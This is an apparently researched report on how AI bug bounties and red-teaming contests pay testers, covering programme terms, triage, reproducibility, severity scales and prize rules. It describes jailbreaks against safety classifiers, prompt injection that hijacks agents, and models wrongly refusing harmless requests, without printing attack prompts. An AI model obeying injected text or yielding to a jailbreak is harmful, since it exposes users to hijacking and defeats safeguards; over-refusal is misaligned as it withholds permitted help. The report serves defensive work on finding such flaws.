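# Incentive design for crowdsourced AI red-teaming and bug bounties

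## Bounties, red-teaming and the information testers hold

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in a product. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and a growing number of artificial intelligence (AI) developers now run them too. The organisation that makes the offer is the sponsor. The people who look for flaws in the hope of payment, whether professionals or amateurs, are testers. Sponsors and testers often meet on a platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that hosts the sponsor's rules, receives reports and tracks each tester's past performance.

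Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer does not want, in order to find its flaws. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. They found little agreement on what the word covers today. In the six exercises they studied, some sponsors gave hand-picked experts months to work, some gave members of the public less than an hour per task, and some set language models to attack other language models. Ways to pay for red-teaming include bounties and salaries. Many testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions.

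"Flaw" is a broader term than "bug". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It uses "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Sponsors pay testers to find flaws because they hope this will reduce the number of incidents.

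### From software to AI

Brundage, Avin and colleagues made an early proposal to extend bounties to AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They argued that people outside an AI company had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems and no formal way to report them, so journalists, civil society groups and customers raised the problems in public instead. They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" and listed what a developer would have to work out beforehand: how much to pay for flaws of different severity, how to evaluate submissions, when to disclose flaws, how to handle fixes, and how to avoid perverse incentives. They also warned that the analogy with software was imperfect. For instance, a sponsor might sensibly pay for a report of a flaw that nobody can yet fix, because accurate documentation is itself useful to users.

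Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021. In 2022 OpenAI held a ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 each in credits for its own service. In a 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore could point to no other sponsors of bounties for AI harms. One researcher felt that OpenAI had learned nothing valuable from the entries, mainly because of how it had set up the contest. Levermore still thought bounties were worth trying. In the format he ranked highest, an independent body would define dangerous capabilities and pay anyone who could elicit them, at a cost of up to $500,000. He suggested two other formats for AI companies. One is an open contest, costing about $50,000, in which a panel judges entries against fairly loose criteria. The other is a week in which about twenty vetted testers work on a private system, costing about $260,000.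 All three costs are his rough guesses. Anthropic ran a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024 and began another round in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the policies of 264 AI vendors and counted seven that changed their rules on AI flaws in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. Even so, 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, while 40% paid bounties.

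### The life of a report

Before testing begins, the sponsor publishes a scope stating which systems people may attack and which flaws qualify for payment. The tester then searches for flaws, which with a chatbot mostly means typing a prompt, reading the answer and trying again. In a bounty, the sponsor doesn't pay for this time.

A tester who finds a flaw submits a report that describes it, its likely effect and how to reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found one form with 7 fields and another with 53. A long form helps the people who check the report, but it puts testers off. Developers told the researchers that a repair depends on knowing the exact model, version and access route, yet most forms collect little beyond the model's name. A tester whose flaw affects several companies' models has to fill in several forms.

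The next step is triage, in which the sponsor or the platform checks the report, ranks its severity and sets aside duplicates, meaning valid reports of a flaw that someone else reported first. Triage is slow. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 testers attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and produced 200 reports in two days. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), some of whom sat on the judging panel, compare handling each report to a small peer review in *To Err is AI*. The panel did the easy checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. Most reports went back to the tester at the first stage.

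The sponsor pays if it accepts the report. The DEF CON panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Most people who sign up for bounties are never paid. When Levermore wrote, fewer than 1% of HackerOne accounts had ever earned a cash prize.

A programmer can often patch a software bug, and then both the sponsor and the tester know it is gone. Many flaws in an AI model have to wait for a future version, as Levermore points out, so testers get less feedback and the sponsor finds it harder to tell what its money bought. At DEF CON, the panel was deciding on changes to OLMo's documentation, not repairs to the model. The reports did lead to one problem the sponsor could fix. While reviewing them, the panel discovered that the event had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than anyone expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, the system prompted the model to refuse instead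 of inserting a guaranteed refusal.

The last stage, if it happens, is disclosure, when the sponsor or the tester publishes the flaw. Nine of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues compared allow disclosure, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

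A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer it fully the next time, whereas a conventional program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single test misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three runs per prompt. Much depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. The models' decisions flipped at a mean rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0, and still flipped at a rate of 7.8% at zero.

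Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a sponsor may fail to reproduce a real flaw that an honest tester reports. Piao and colleagues found five vendors, including Meta, that gave lack of reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI flaws. The variation also lets a dishonest tester run one prompt two hundred times and submit only the one bad answer. The DEF CON organisers guarded against that by logging every prompt and output, so that testers couldn't show only the failures. They also had to distinguish a single bad answer, which may only reflect the model's known failure rate, from a systematic flaw, which the tester has to demonstrate by showing a general pattern of failure. They eventually priced an interesting single prompt at $50 and evidence of systematic failure at $500.

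AI flaws also involve more judgement than software flaws, because whether an answer is harmful is often not a question of fact, as it is when a program leaks a password. Some DEF CON reports depended on the user's reasons for asking, since a refusal would have been wrong if the purpose was benign. Others depended on culture and law, because certain depictions of religious figures are taboo in one place and welcome in another. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming by whether people broadly agree about the risk under study. They found that 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks on which people agree, such as the leaking of private information. If paid testers look for the same things as researchers do, fair-minded judges could disagree about much of what they submit, which would make it hard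 for testers to predict what they will be paid.

Piao and colleagues describe a rival view that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The rules of software bounties probably work well enough for flaws of that sort, but they work badly for harmful answers, because the sponsor has to state what it intends the model to do before anyone can show that the model falls short. McGregor and colleagues had to write new documentation for OLMo for this reason.

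### What the sponsor cannot see

Sponsors can only partly see how hard a tester works, what the tester has found and whom the tester knows. If they could see all of this, they could hire the best people and pay for their time, with little need for an elaborate payment rule.

Effort is the most familiar of these problems. A sponsor that pays testers by the hour may get little work for its money. Paying per finding is better, but it encourages testers to look for easy findings and neglect harder ones. Feffer and colleagues report that testers with little time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and that harder areas may have gone untested. At DEF CON, the $50 prize brought in jailbreaks that testers could mass-produce, and the panel removed jailbreaks from that tier at the end of the first day. But McGregor and colleagues believe that one security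 engineer would have given up without the small prize, and he went on to produce systematic reports and earn $2,350 in total. A sponsor that hosts its own model can log a tester's queries, but not the thinking between them or practice runs on another company's model.

The tester's findings are even harder to observe. Suppose a landlord offers a tenant $20 for every leak she reports, and only she knows how many there are. When one burst pipe drips into three rooms, she files three reports. If she hears that the offer will rise to $50 next month, she waits to report the leak in the bathroom. Similarly, a tester with a universal jailbreak can report it once, split it into a dozen smaller jailbreaks, or hold it back for a better offer.

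Testers may also know other people who would be good at finding flaws. The right person to test a model may be a chemist or a speaker of a rare language whom the sponsor has never heard of but another tester knows. If only the best entry wins a prize, testers have a reason not to mention strong rivals. If the sponsor instead pays them for each new entrant, they have a reason to sign up people regardless of skill, or even to invent them. A sponsor can offer a referral reward, which pays a tester when someone they recruited finds a flaw or does the work, but it then needs a record of who recruited whom.

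### What a payment rule has to achieve

Economists call any rule of this kind a mechanism. It determines how much each participant receives, based on what participants do and say. The landlord's $20 per leak is a mechanism, and so is a ten-page bounty policy.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no participant gains by lying or hiding information. The landlord's rule is not incentive-compatible because the tenant earns more by counting one pipe three times. Paying per pipe repaired would remove that incentive, but the tenant might still wait for a higher price.

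Economists call a mechanism "individually rational" if a participant can expect to end up no worse off by joining than by staying away. This condition is hard to meet for testers because they search at their own expense and most of them earn nothing. Even a large advertised prize may not make joining worthwhile.

A mechanism is budget-feasible if its payments never exceed the sponsor's budget, whatever testers find. A promise of $500 for every jailbreak is not budget-feasible unless the sponsor caps the number it will pay for. The requirements to stay within budget, give testers no reason to lie and attract many reports conflict with each other. For example, a sponsor that pays nobody meets the first two but will not get many reports.

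A Sybil is an extra account that one participant secretly runs under a fake identity. Such accounts are easy to create online. An incentive rule that withstands any lie a tester could tell from one account may still fail when the tester opens ten, because the tester can have the accounts recruit one another, or agree with one another when the sponsor asks for independent opinions.

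## What AI bounty programmes pay for

The terms of a bounty turn "the model misbehaved" into a claim that someone can check, which a sponsor needs before it can pay a tester. They set the scope, how often the tester must be able to reproduce the behaviour, what evidence of harm a report needs, and who may take part. Testers read these terms before deciding what to work on, so the terms also affect which flaws testers look for.

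OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, offered up to $20,000 for security holes but excluded model safety problems, which the company asked testers to report through a separate form. OpenAI said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A 2024 copy of the rules shows that OpenAI still paid nothing for model issues, apart from a possible reward for academic research in very limited cases. When Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic now both pay for some of these flaws, on narrow terms.

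### OpenAI's three programmes

The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March, mostly concerns agents, meaning AI systems that browse, send messages or run code on a user's behalf. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, and the agent obeys the text as if the user had typed it. The tester must show that the planted text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also pays for reports of agents performing forbidden actions on its website at scale, outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways round its account controls, such as evading a ban. Reports of other harmful agent behaviour must show "plausible and material harm".

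OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks from the programme, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a discrete step to fix it, but the company decides case by case. The top reward is $7,500, which SecurityWeek says is for a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue.

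OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in a private programme on biology. In the September 2025 round, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first tester whose prompt got answers to all five without triggering moderation. It admitted only people OpenAI had vetted, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since 27 July only GPT-5.6 has been in scope. The July announcement omits the words "first" and "five questions", so applicants can't tell from it whether a second universal jailbreak would earn anything.

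The largest sums are for conventional security holes. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical hole in a core product can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI multiplies the base by bonuses. For its top example, Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a bonus for testers in the highest loyalty tier. The total is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

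$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers turn a $30,000 base into about $51,577. That matches another of OpenAI's examples, a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, which would previously have earned $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Both totals are illustrations, and OpenAI has not said it has paid either. OpenAI announced this increase only for its security bounty. Its highest-paid security flaw is now worth about 23 times the top reward in the Safety Bug Bounty, so a tester who can do both kinds of work has a strong reason to choose security.

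### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI systems that accompany a model to detect and block dangerous uses. Accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest protected model. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy, and pays on a sliding scale. It does not disclose the grading rubric and reserves the right to decide what counts. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement but may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

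Google's public terms resemble those of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what Google pays people to report: harmful actions by AI systems after a prompt injection, leaks of a user's private data, convincing phishing attacks, theft of a model's parameters, and several kinds of interference with another person's account. Rewards go up to $20,000 and depend on the flaw's severity and the product's importance, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research tool. Google pays nothing for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, or for false statements by the model.

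| Programme | Terms dated | What qualifies | Top reward | Access and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Harmful acts by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no general jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety challenge | $50,000 | By application; non-disclosure agreement |
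| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | November 2026 | Conventional security holes | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Novel universal jailbreaks that yield detailed answers to set biological questions | $35,000 | By application; non-disclosure agreement |
| Google's AI bounty | 2026 | Harmful acts by AI systems, data leaks, model theft; no forbidden text | $20,000 | Public |

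Public programmes mostly pay for flaws that let someone else harm the user, such as by hijacking her agent or stealing her data. Private programmes pay for flaws that let the user get the model's help with a weapon. A sponsor can judge the first kind of flaw much as it would judge a software bug, because it can point to a person who lost something. To judge the second kind, it has to decide how much a dangerous answer would help, so it gives every tester the same questions and knows in advance what a good answer would contain.

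### What Anthropic's exam found

Anthropic has used this format since 2024. In August that year, it announced a programme that offered invited testers early access to unreleased safeguards and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In a test of prototype classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak.

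Testers spent an average of about 16 hours each. A tester who had got four answers out of the model by then might reasonably have stopped, since partial results didn't count under the definition. The finding therefore reflects both how well the classifiers worked and how long people will work towards a prize they probably won't win.

Anthropic then opened an eight-level challenge to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that the organisers called borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. An unbroken record in one bounty is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will hold in the next. The tasks had also changed, so public access may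 not explain the different outcome.

Anthropic then ran an invitation-only round in May 2025 with a top reward of $25,000. When that round ended, it immediately moved the testers to the classifiers protecting its new model, Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The current programme has no end date, which suits classifiers that keep changing, since a result from one version may not apply to the next.

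### One bad answer or a pattern

The organisers of the 2024 Generative Red Team challenge (GRT-2) at DEF CON did not give participants set questions. They eventually paid ten times as much for evidence that OLMo failed systematically as for a single interesting prompt.

The difference is partly statistical. Suppose a developer states that its model gives a harmful answer to 2% of risky prompts. A tester who submits one harmful answer has told the developer nothing new. If she writes 50 prompts about one topic and ten produce harmful answers, that is new information, because at a failure rate of 2% the chance of ten or more failures is about one in 20 million.

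Testers can manufacture weaker evidence more easily. Four failures in 50 would happen by luck about 1.8% of the time, but a tester who tries fifty topics has roughly a 59% chance of seeing at least one such result even if nothing is wrong. If she reports only the worst topic, the result will look convincing. A sponsor that pays for patterns therefore needs to see the failed searches as well as the successful one, which is a good reason to log every prompt, as the DEF CON organisers did.

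Patterns also take testers more work to find. With the DEF CON prizes of $50 for a single prompt and $500 for a pattern, a tester who can produce a qualifying single prompt every ten minutes earns more from patterns only if each takes her less than 100 minutes. A sponsor that wants patterns can raise the prize for them, limit how many single-prompt prizes a person can win, or stop paying for the easiest kind of single prompt, as the DEF CON panel did.

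### What a 50% threshold leaves out

OpenAI also requires repeated evidence for prompt injection, but its threshold is based on how often the attack works, so an attack that succeeds 5% of the time doesn't qualify, however bad the consequences. At DEF CON, a 5% failure rate could count if it was higher than the model's documentation implied.

The rule reduces the work of triage. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 2% of the time, she needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance. At that rate, a sponsor with hundreds of reports to check, some of them invented, would have to automate the checking or hire a lot of reviewers.

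But attackers can repeat themselves too. Someone who plants text that hijacks one agent in 50, on a page that 10,000 agents will read, can expect to hijack 200 of them. If an attacker can retry an attack that works 2% of the time, his chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A tester who finds an attack that works less than half the time can drop it or keep working until it succeeds more often. The sponsor may learn more about the cause from the extra work, but the report is delayed, and if the tester never gets past 50%, the sponsor may never learn of the attack.

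It is hard to measure whether an attack meets the threshold when its true success rate is close to it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs. If a reviewer runs each attack ten times and accepts those that succeed at least five times, the reviewer will reject about 17% of attacks whose true success rate is 60% and accept about 37% of those whose true rate is 40%. Honest testers with nearly identical findings will get different decisions, and some will suspect the sponsor of cheating them. Sponsors could avoid much of this by publishing the number of runs and the settings.

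A better rule would probably consider the success rate, the number of people exposed and the harm to each, so that a rare but disastrous failure could still qualify. According to the Forum post, OpenAI's detailed rules on the platform Bugcrowd call for consistent reproducibility but accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" when the impact is high, provided that the tester shows the result was not a fluke. The announcement does not mention this exception.

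### Grading severity

Most bounties pay more for worse flaws, so programmes need a way to rate severity. Software companies have a common scoring system for security flaws, CVSS. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

A reviewer scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many different kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The total score gives a provisional level, which the reviewer can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak takes an attacker no further than their existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0.

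Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a security hole in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the hole at that time would have rated as severe. The same behaviour would score zero today, since every scanner can find Log4Shell. A tester paid on such a scale would have reason to report quickly, because her finding loses value as other tools improve.

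A sponsor that uses the scale to set bounty rewards should leave out the fourth question, which scores how easy a technique is to discover. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted tester has kept confidential can get zero. That makes sense for measuring danger, but a bounty based on it would pay a tester more for a jailbreak after she had leaked it. Anthropic proposes the scale as a common language for companies and governments, and attaches no prices to it.

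Scoring breadth can also undervalue serious findings. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if it exposes a critical hole in software that millions of people use. Anthropic allows reviewers to raise the level in such a case. The published terms of its biology bounty, which pays only for universal jailbreaks, include no equivalent provision.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* gives triage as one reason for wanting a shared standard. Two companies can rank the same jailbreak differently, and a tester can't predict either ranking. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a similar scale, with four scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying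 on the scale before then.

### Prizes for the first finder

An all-or-nothing challenge with one winner is simple to run and caps the sponsor's bill, but it discourages skilled testers who start late. A tester might expect to spend 60 hours on the GPT-5.5 challenge and give herself a one-in-five chance of clearing all five questions. If nobody else were competing, the $25,000 prize would be worth $5,000 to her on average, or $83 an hour. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that someone else will win first, that falls to $1,500, or $25 an hour. OpenAI admitted testers to that round in batches, so those in later batches faced worse odds from the start.

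Partial credit would help researchers whose prompts are dangerous but fail the test, but OpenAI grants it at its own discretion and publishes no amounts. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting a full answer to each question, independently of the others. It would clear five questions in one pass about 33% of the time, and ten questions about 11% of the time. OpenAI cut the test from ten questions to five, which made the prize much easier to win with an imperfect jailbreak.

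Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so a second finder with a different technique can still earn a bounty. This keeps late entrants interested and gives everyone a reason to report before somebody else submits the same idea. Testers also have no reason to split one discovery into several smaller ones, since none of the pieces would be universal enough to qualify. However, the sponsor has to decide whether a jailbreak is new or a variation on an old one, which is difficult, and testers have to trust that decision because they can't see what others have submitted.

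### Where excluded findings go

A tester who finds a flaw that no bounty covers can still post it online, where it may win her an audience or a job offer. According to the Forum post, many people already look for safety flaws in chatbots and share them on Twitter for fun. If a bounty excludes these flaws, people still look for them but lose a financial reason to tell the company first.

Companies can accept reports without paying for them. OpenAI had its separate form, and in May 2025 Anthropic began taking reports of universal jailbreaks from the public as well as from invited testers. According to the Forum post, Anthropic promised to contact successful submitters within seven days but mentioned no reward. One stated aim of Anthropic's paid programme is now to provide a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already circulating. An unpaid channel probably works for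 people who want to help or who have no use for publicity, but it offers little to someone who has spent a week on a jailbreak.

Restricting access can also discourage people from reporting what they find. An outsider who finds a universal jailbreak by chance has to apply to the private programme, wait, and sign a non-disclosure agreement before she knows whether her finding qualifies. Once she joins, she can no longer publish it. Someone who expects to be turned down, perhaps because she has no record in security or biology, may not apply at all.

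### The case for broader terms

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that all these programmes are too narrow. A company that tests its models carefully will already have dealt with the obvious dangers, so the remaining harm will come from unusual cases it missed, which outsiders are well placed to find. The post argues that the 50% threshold is far too high because a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. It recommends that companies pay for any flaw that could cause substantial harm and can't reasonably be blamed on user error. It also recommends larger top rewards, easier entry to the private programmes, and published examples of accepted and rejected reports.

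The argument about terrorists is right about jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's 50% rule, which covers prompt injection and data theft. OpenAI's biology bounty has no published percentage. The objection about agents does apply to the rule, because an attack that rarely works can still do great damage when many people are exposed to it.

The post dates the start of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty to July 2025, some months before the public announcement. It found that only six reports had ever earned a reward, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post offers three possible explanations: OpenAI's systems may be fairly robust, which its author thinks most likely; too few people may know about the programme; or OpenAI may be defining flaws narrowly to save money. The six payments don't show which explanation is right. Knowing how many reports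 were rejected, and why, would help a great deal, but OpenAI doesn't publish this.

The most practical reason for sponsors' caution is triage. Anthropic kept its May 2025 round invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions, and a programme that accepted reports of any odd chatbot answer would attract far more of them than one limited to hijacked agents. The post suggests that language models could grade submissions. That might work for an exam with fixed questions, but it is riskier for open-ended reports, where a tester would be paid for persuading the grader.

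OpenAI's other reason is that it cannot fix many of these flaws. The current rules, as quoted in the post, exclude disallowed content because it is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A company that protects its model with classifiers can adjust them when someone gets past them, and OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for jailbreaks in biology. The argument still holds for rude language and for many disputed judgements about harm, where a company might receive thousands of valid reports and have no useful way to act on them. It is a poor reason to refuse payment for serious flaws, because a company can restrict access to the model or delay the next release even if it can't yet fix the flaw.

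Dangerous content is the hardest problem in opening the private programmes to more people. To prove that a biological jailbreak works, a tester has to obtain the information the safeguard is meant to withhold. A public bounty would invite strangers to do that, and a public archive of winning entries would show others how. The post accepts that companies would have to leave out anything that could help an attacker. It also suggests a compromise, in which people without credentials sign a non-disclosure agreement and test their methods in an environment that contains no sensitive information. Harmless stand-in questions would let a company find out who is good at breaking classifiers before trusting them with the real ones, but it would still have to check whether a jailbreak that works on the stand-ins also works on biology.

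## Dividing the money among testers

After deciding which flaws qualify, a sponsor must choose how to divide the money among the people who find them. It can pay everything to the first person who submits a valid report, award prizes by rank, pay a fixed sum per finding, or pay in proportion to what each finding adds to those the sponsor already has. Many programmes mix these rules. The choice affects how hard testers work, whether they all search in the same place, and whether they gain by sharing or copying findings.

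### All to the first valid report

A typical bounty pays the first person to report a flaw and gives nothing for duplicates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology challenge applied the same rule to a whole contest.

The rule turns testing into a race. As in that challenge, each extra rival lowers what a tester can expect to earn, and the losers' work is wasted. If five equally skilled testers each spend $300 worth of time looking for a flaw that pays $1,000, each can expect to earn only $200, and together they spend $1,500 worth of time to produce one report.

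Many testers can find the same flaw. In September 2025, 217 teams solved at least one task in a ten-day AI hacking contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 213 of them solved the introductory task and 74 solved the last one. The organisers set these tasks for everyone, so the overlap was intended. But if the first task had been a flaw in a bounty programme that paid only the first team to report it, 212 teams would have earned nothing.

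Experienced testers respond by looking where others don't. A tester who is certain to find an easy flaw, but has nine equally fast rivals, can expect $100 from a $1,000 prize. If she has a 20% chance of finding an obscure flaw that nobody else is looking for, she can expect $200. Paying only the first finder therefore spreads testers out somewhat, provided they can guess where others are looking.

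A winner-take-all prize also discourages testers from sharing. Two testers who each have half of a jailbreak could finish it together, but either could take the other's half and claim the whole prize. Copying is less of a problem while reports stay private. If the organiser publishes entries as they arrive, someone can make a trivial improvement to the leading entry and win everything.

### Prizes by rank

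Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, in which teams tried to hijack an AI email assistant, is a simple example of prizes awarded by rank. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (Microsoft, 2024) lists prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four teams. Harder levels earned more points, and ties went to the team that had solved its levels sooner on average.

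Prizes based on rank cap the sponsor's spending and encourage people to keep looking for flaws after finding one. The incentive is strongest for teams close to a prize boundary. A team far below the last prize-winning place has no financial reason to continue, and neither does a leader whom nobody can catch. Offering more, smaller prizes keeps more people involved but leaves less for the winner.

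Every team gets points for the same levels, so the contest encourages duplicated work. That helps a sponsor that wants to compare attackers or measure how often a defence fails, but it is wasteful for one that wants as many different flaws as possible.

A team that shares a technique can lose its place to a rival, so some contests pay teams to share. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a $37,500 award, given partway through a contest to build puzzle-solving AI, for leading solutions that their creators had made open source. Red-teaming sponsors would find this harder to copy, because publishing a working attack could help real attackers.

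Rankings also reward spending on tools. The security firm OtterSec argues that AI can now solve most standard hacking-contest challenges in one attempt, and that the contests have become "pay-to-win". In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), the firm committed $100,000 to new contest formats in which the leaderboard would still be meaningful.

### A fixed sum per finding

A fixed price is easier for testers to understand. If a valid finding earns $50, a tester keeps working until the next one would take time she values at more than $50. She doesn't have to guess how good her rivals are, at least if the sponsor pays everyone who reports the same flaw. But she looks for the easiest flaws that qualify, as the DEF CON organisers discovered when their $50 prize attracted mass-produced jailbreaks.

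Paying for duplicates is expensive. At $50 per report, the introductory task in the HackerOne contest would have cost a sponsor $10,650. Paying for duplicates also gives testers a reason to share too much, since one tester can pass a jailbreak to twenty friends, who all submit it and give her a cut. Paying only the first reporter avoids this but brings back the race to report first.

A fixed sum also encourages testers to split one jailbreak into many reports. To prevent that, the sponsor needs a rule for when two reports describe the same flaw, but with language models that is often a matter of opinion.

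### How Gray Swan's Arena mixes the rules

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up in Pittsburgh, runs Arena, an online platform where people compete to make AI models break their rules. It relaunched the platform on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier prompt injection contest had a $40,000 prize pool and 464 participants.

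Gray Swan published a detailed prize split for a $171,800 contest in March and April 2025, though the 2026 contest may divide its money differently. Testers attacked anonymous AI agents in four waves, each with its own list of forbidden behaviours. A "break" meant getting one model to show one of these behaviours. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists five pots:

| Pot | Amount | How Gray Swan divided it |
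|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | By rank, to between 40 and 100 people at a time |
| Quantity | $45,000 | Equally among all breaks in a period |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 to the first person to break every target behaviour in a wave on a given model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each to the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models wrongly refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each to the first 50 new users to score a break |

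Half the money was divided by rank. The quantity pot paid the same amount for every break, and that amount fell as testers found more. In Gray Swan's example, if testers found 3,000 breaks and the pot held $15,000, each break would earn $5. The company knew its total cost in advance, but testers didn't know what a break would be worth until the period ended.

A tester could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so repeating the same break added nothing to their score. But two testers could both score with the same technique, and one technique that worked on every model counted many times. The rules therefore encouraged each tester to attempt many behaviours on many models, but did not encourage testers to divide the work among themselves.

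They also gave testers a reason to open a second account. A tester with 100 of the 3,000 breaks would earn $500 from the quantity pot. If she resubmitted them all from another account, her two accounts would have 200 of the 3,100 breaks and earn about $968. Gray Swan allowed one registration per person, banned automated tools, and told participants to keep their breaks private until 30 days after the event. In the relaunched Arena, a human has to operate each AI agent being tested, according to Kahn.

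Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that the 2025 contest attracted nearly 2,000 testers, who made 1.8 million attempts and achieved 62,000 breaks. The whole pool came to less than $90 per tester, so pay can't have been the main attraction for most of them. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a security engineer who earned $10,000 in nearly a year on Arena. He had entered more than 1,000 challenges, averaging less than $10 each, and said he had started for fun.

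### Paying for what a finding adds

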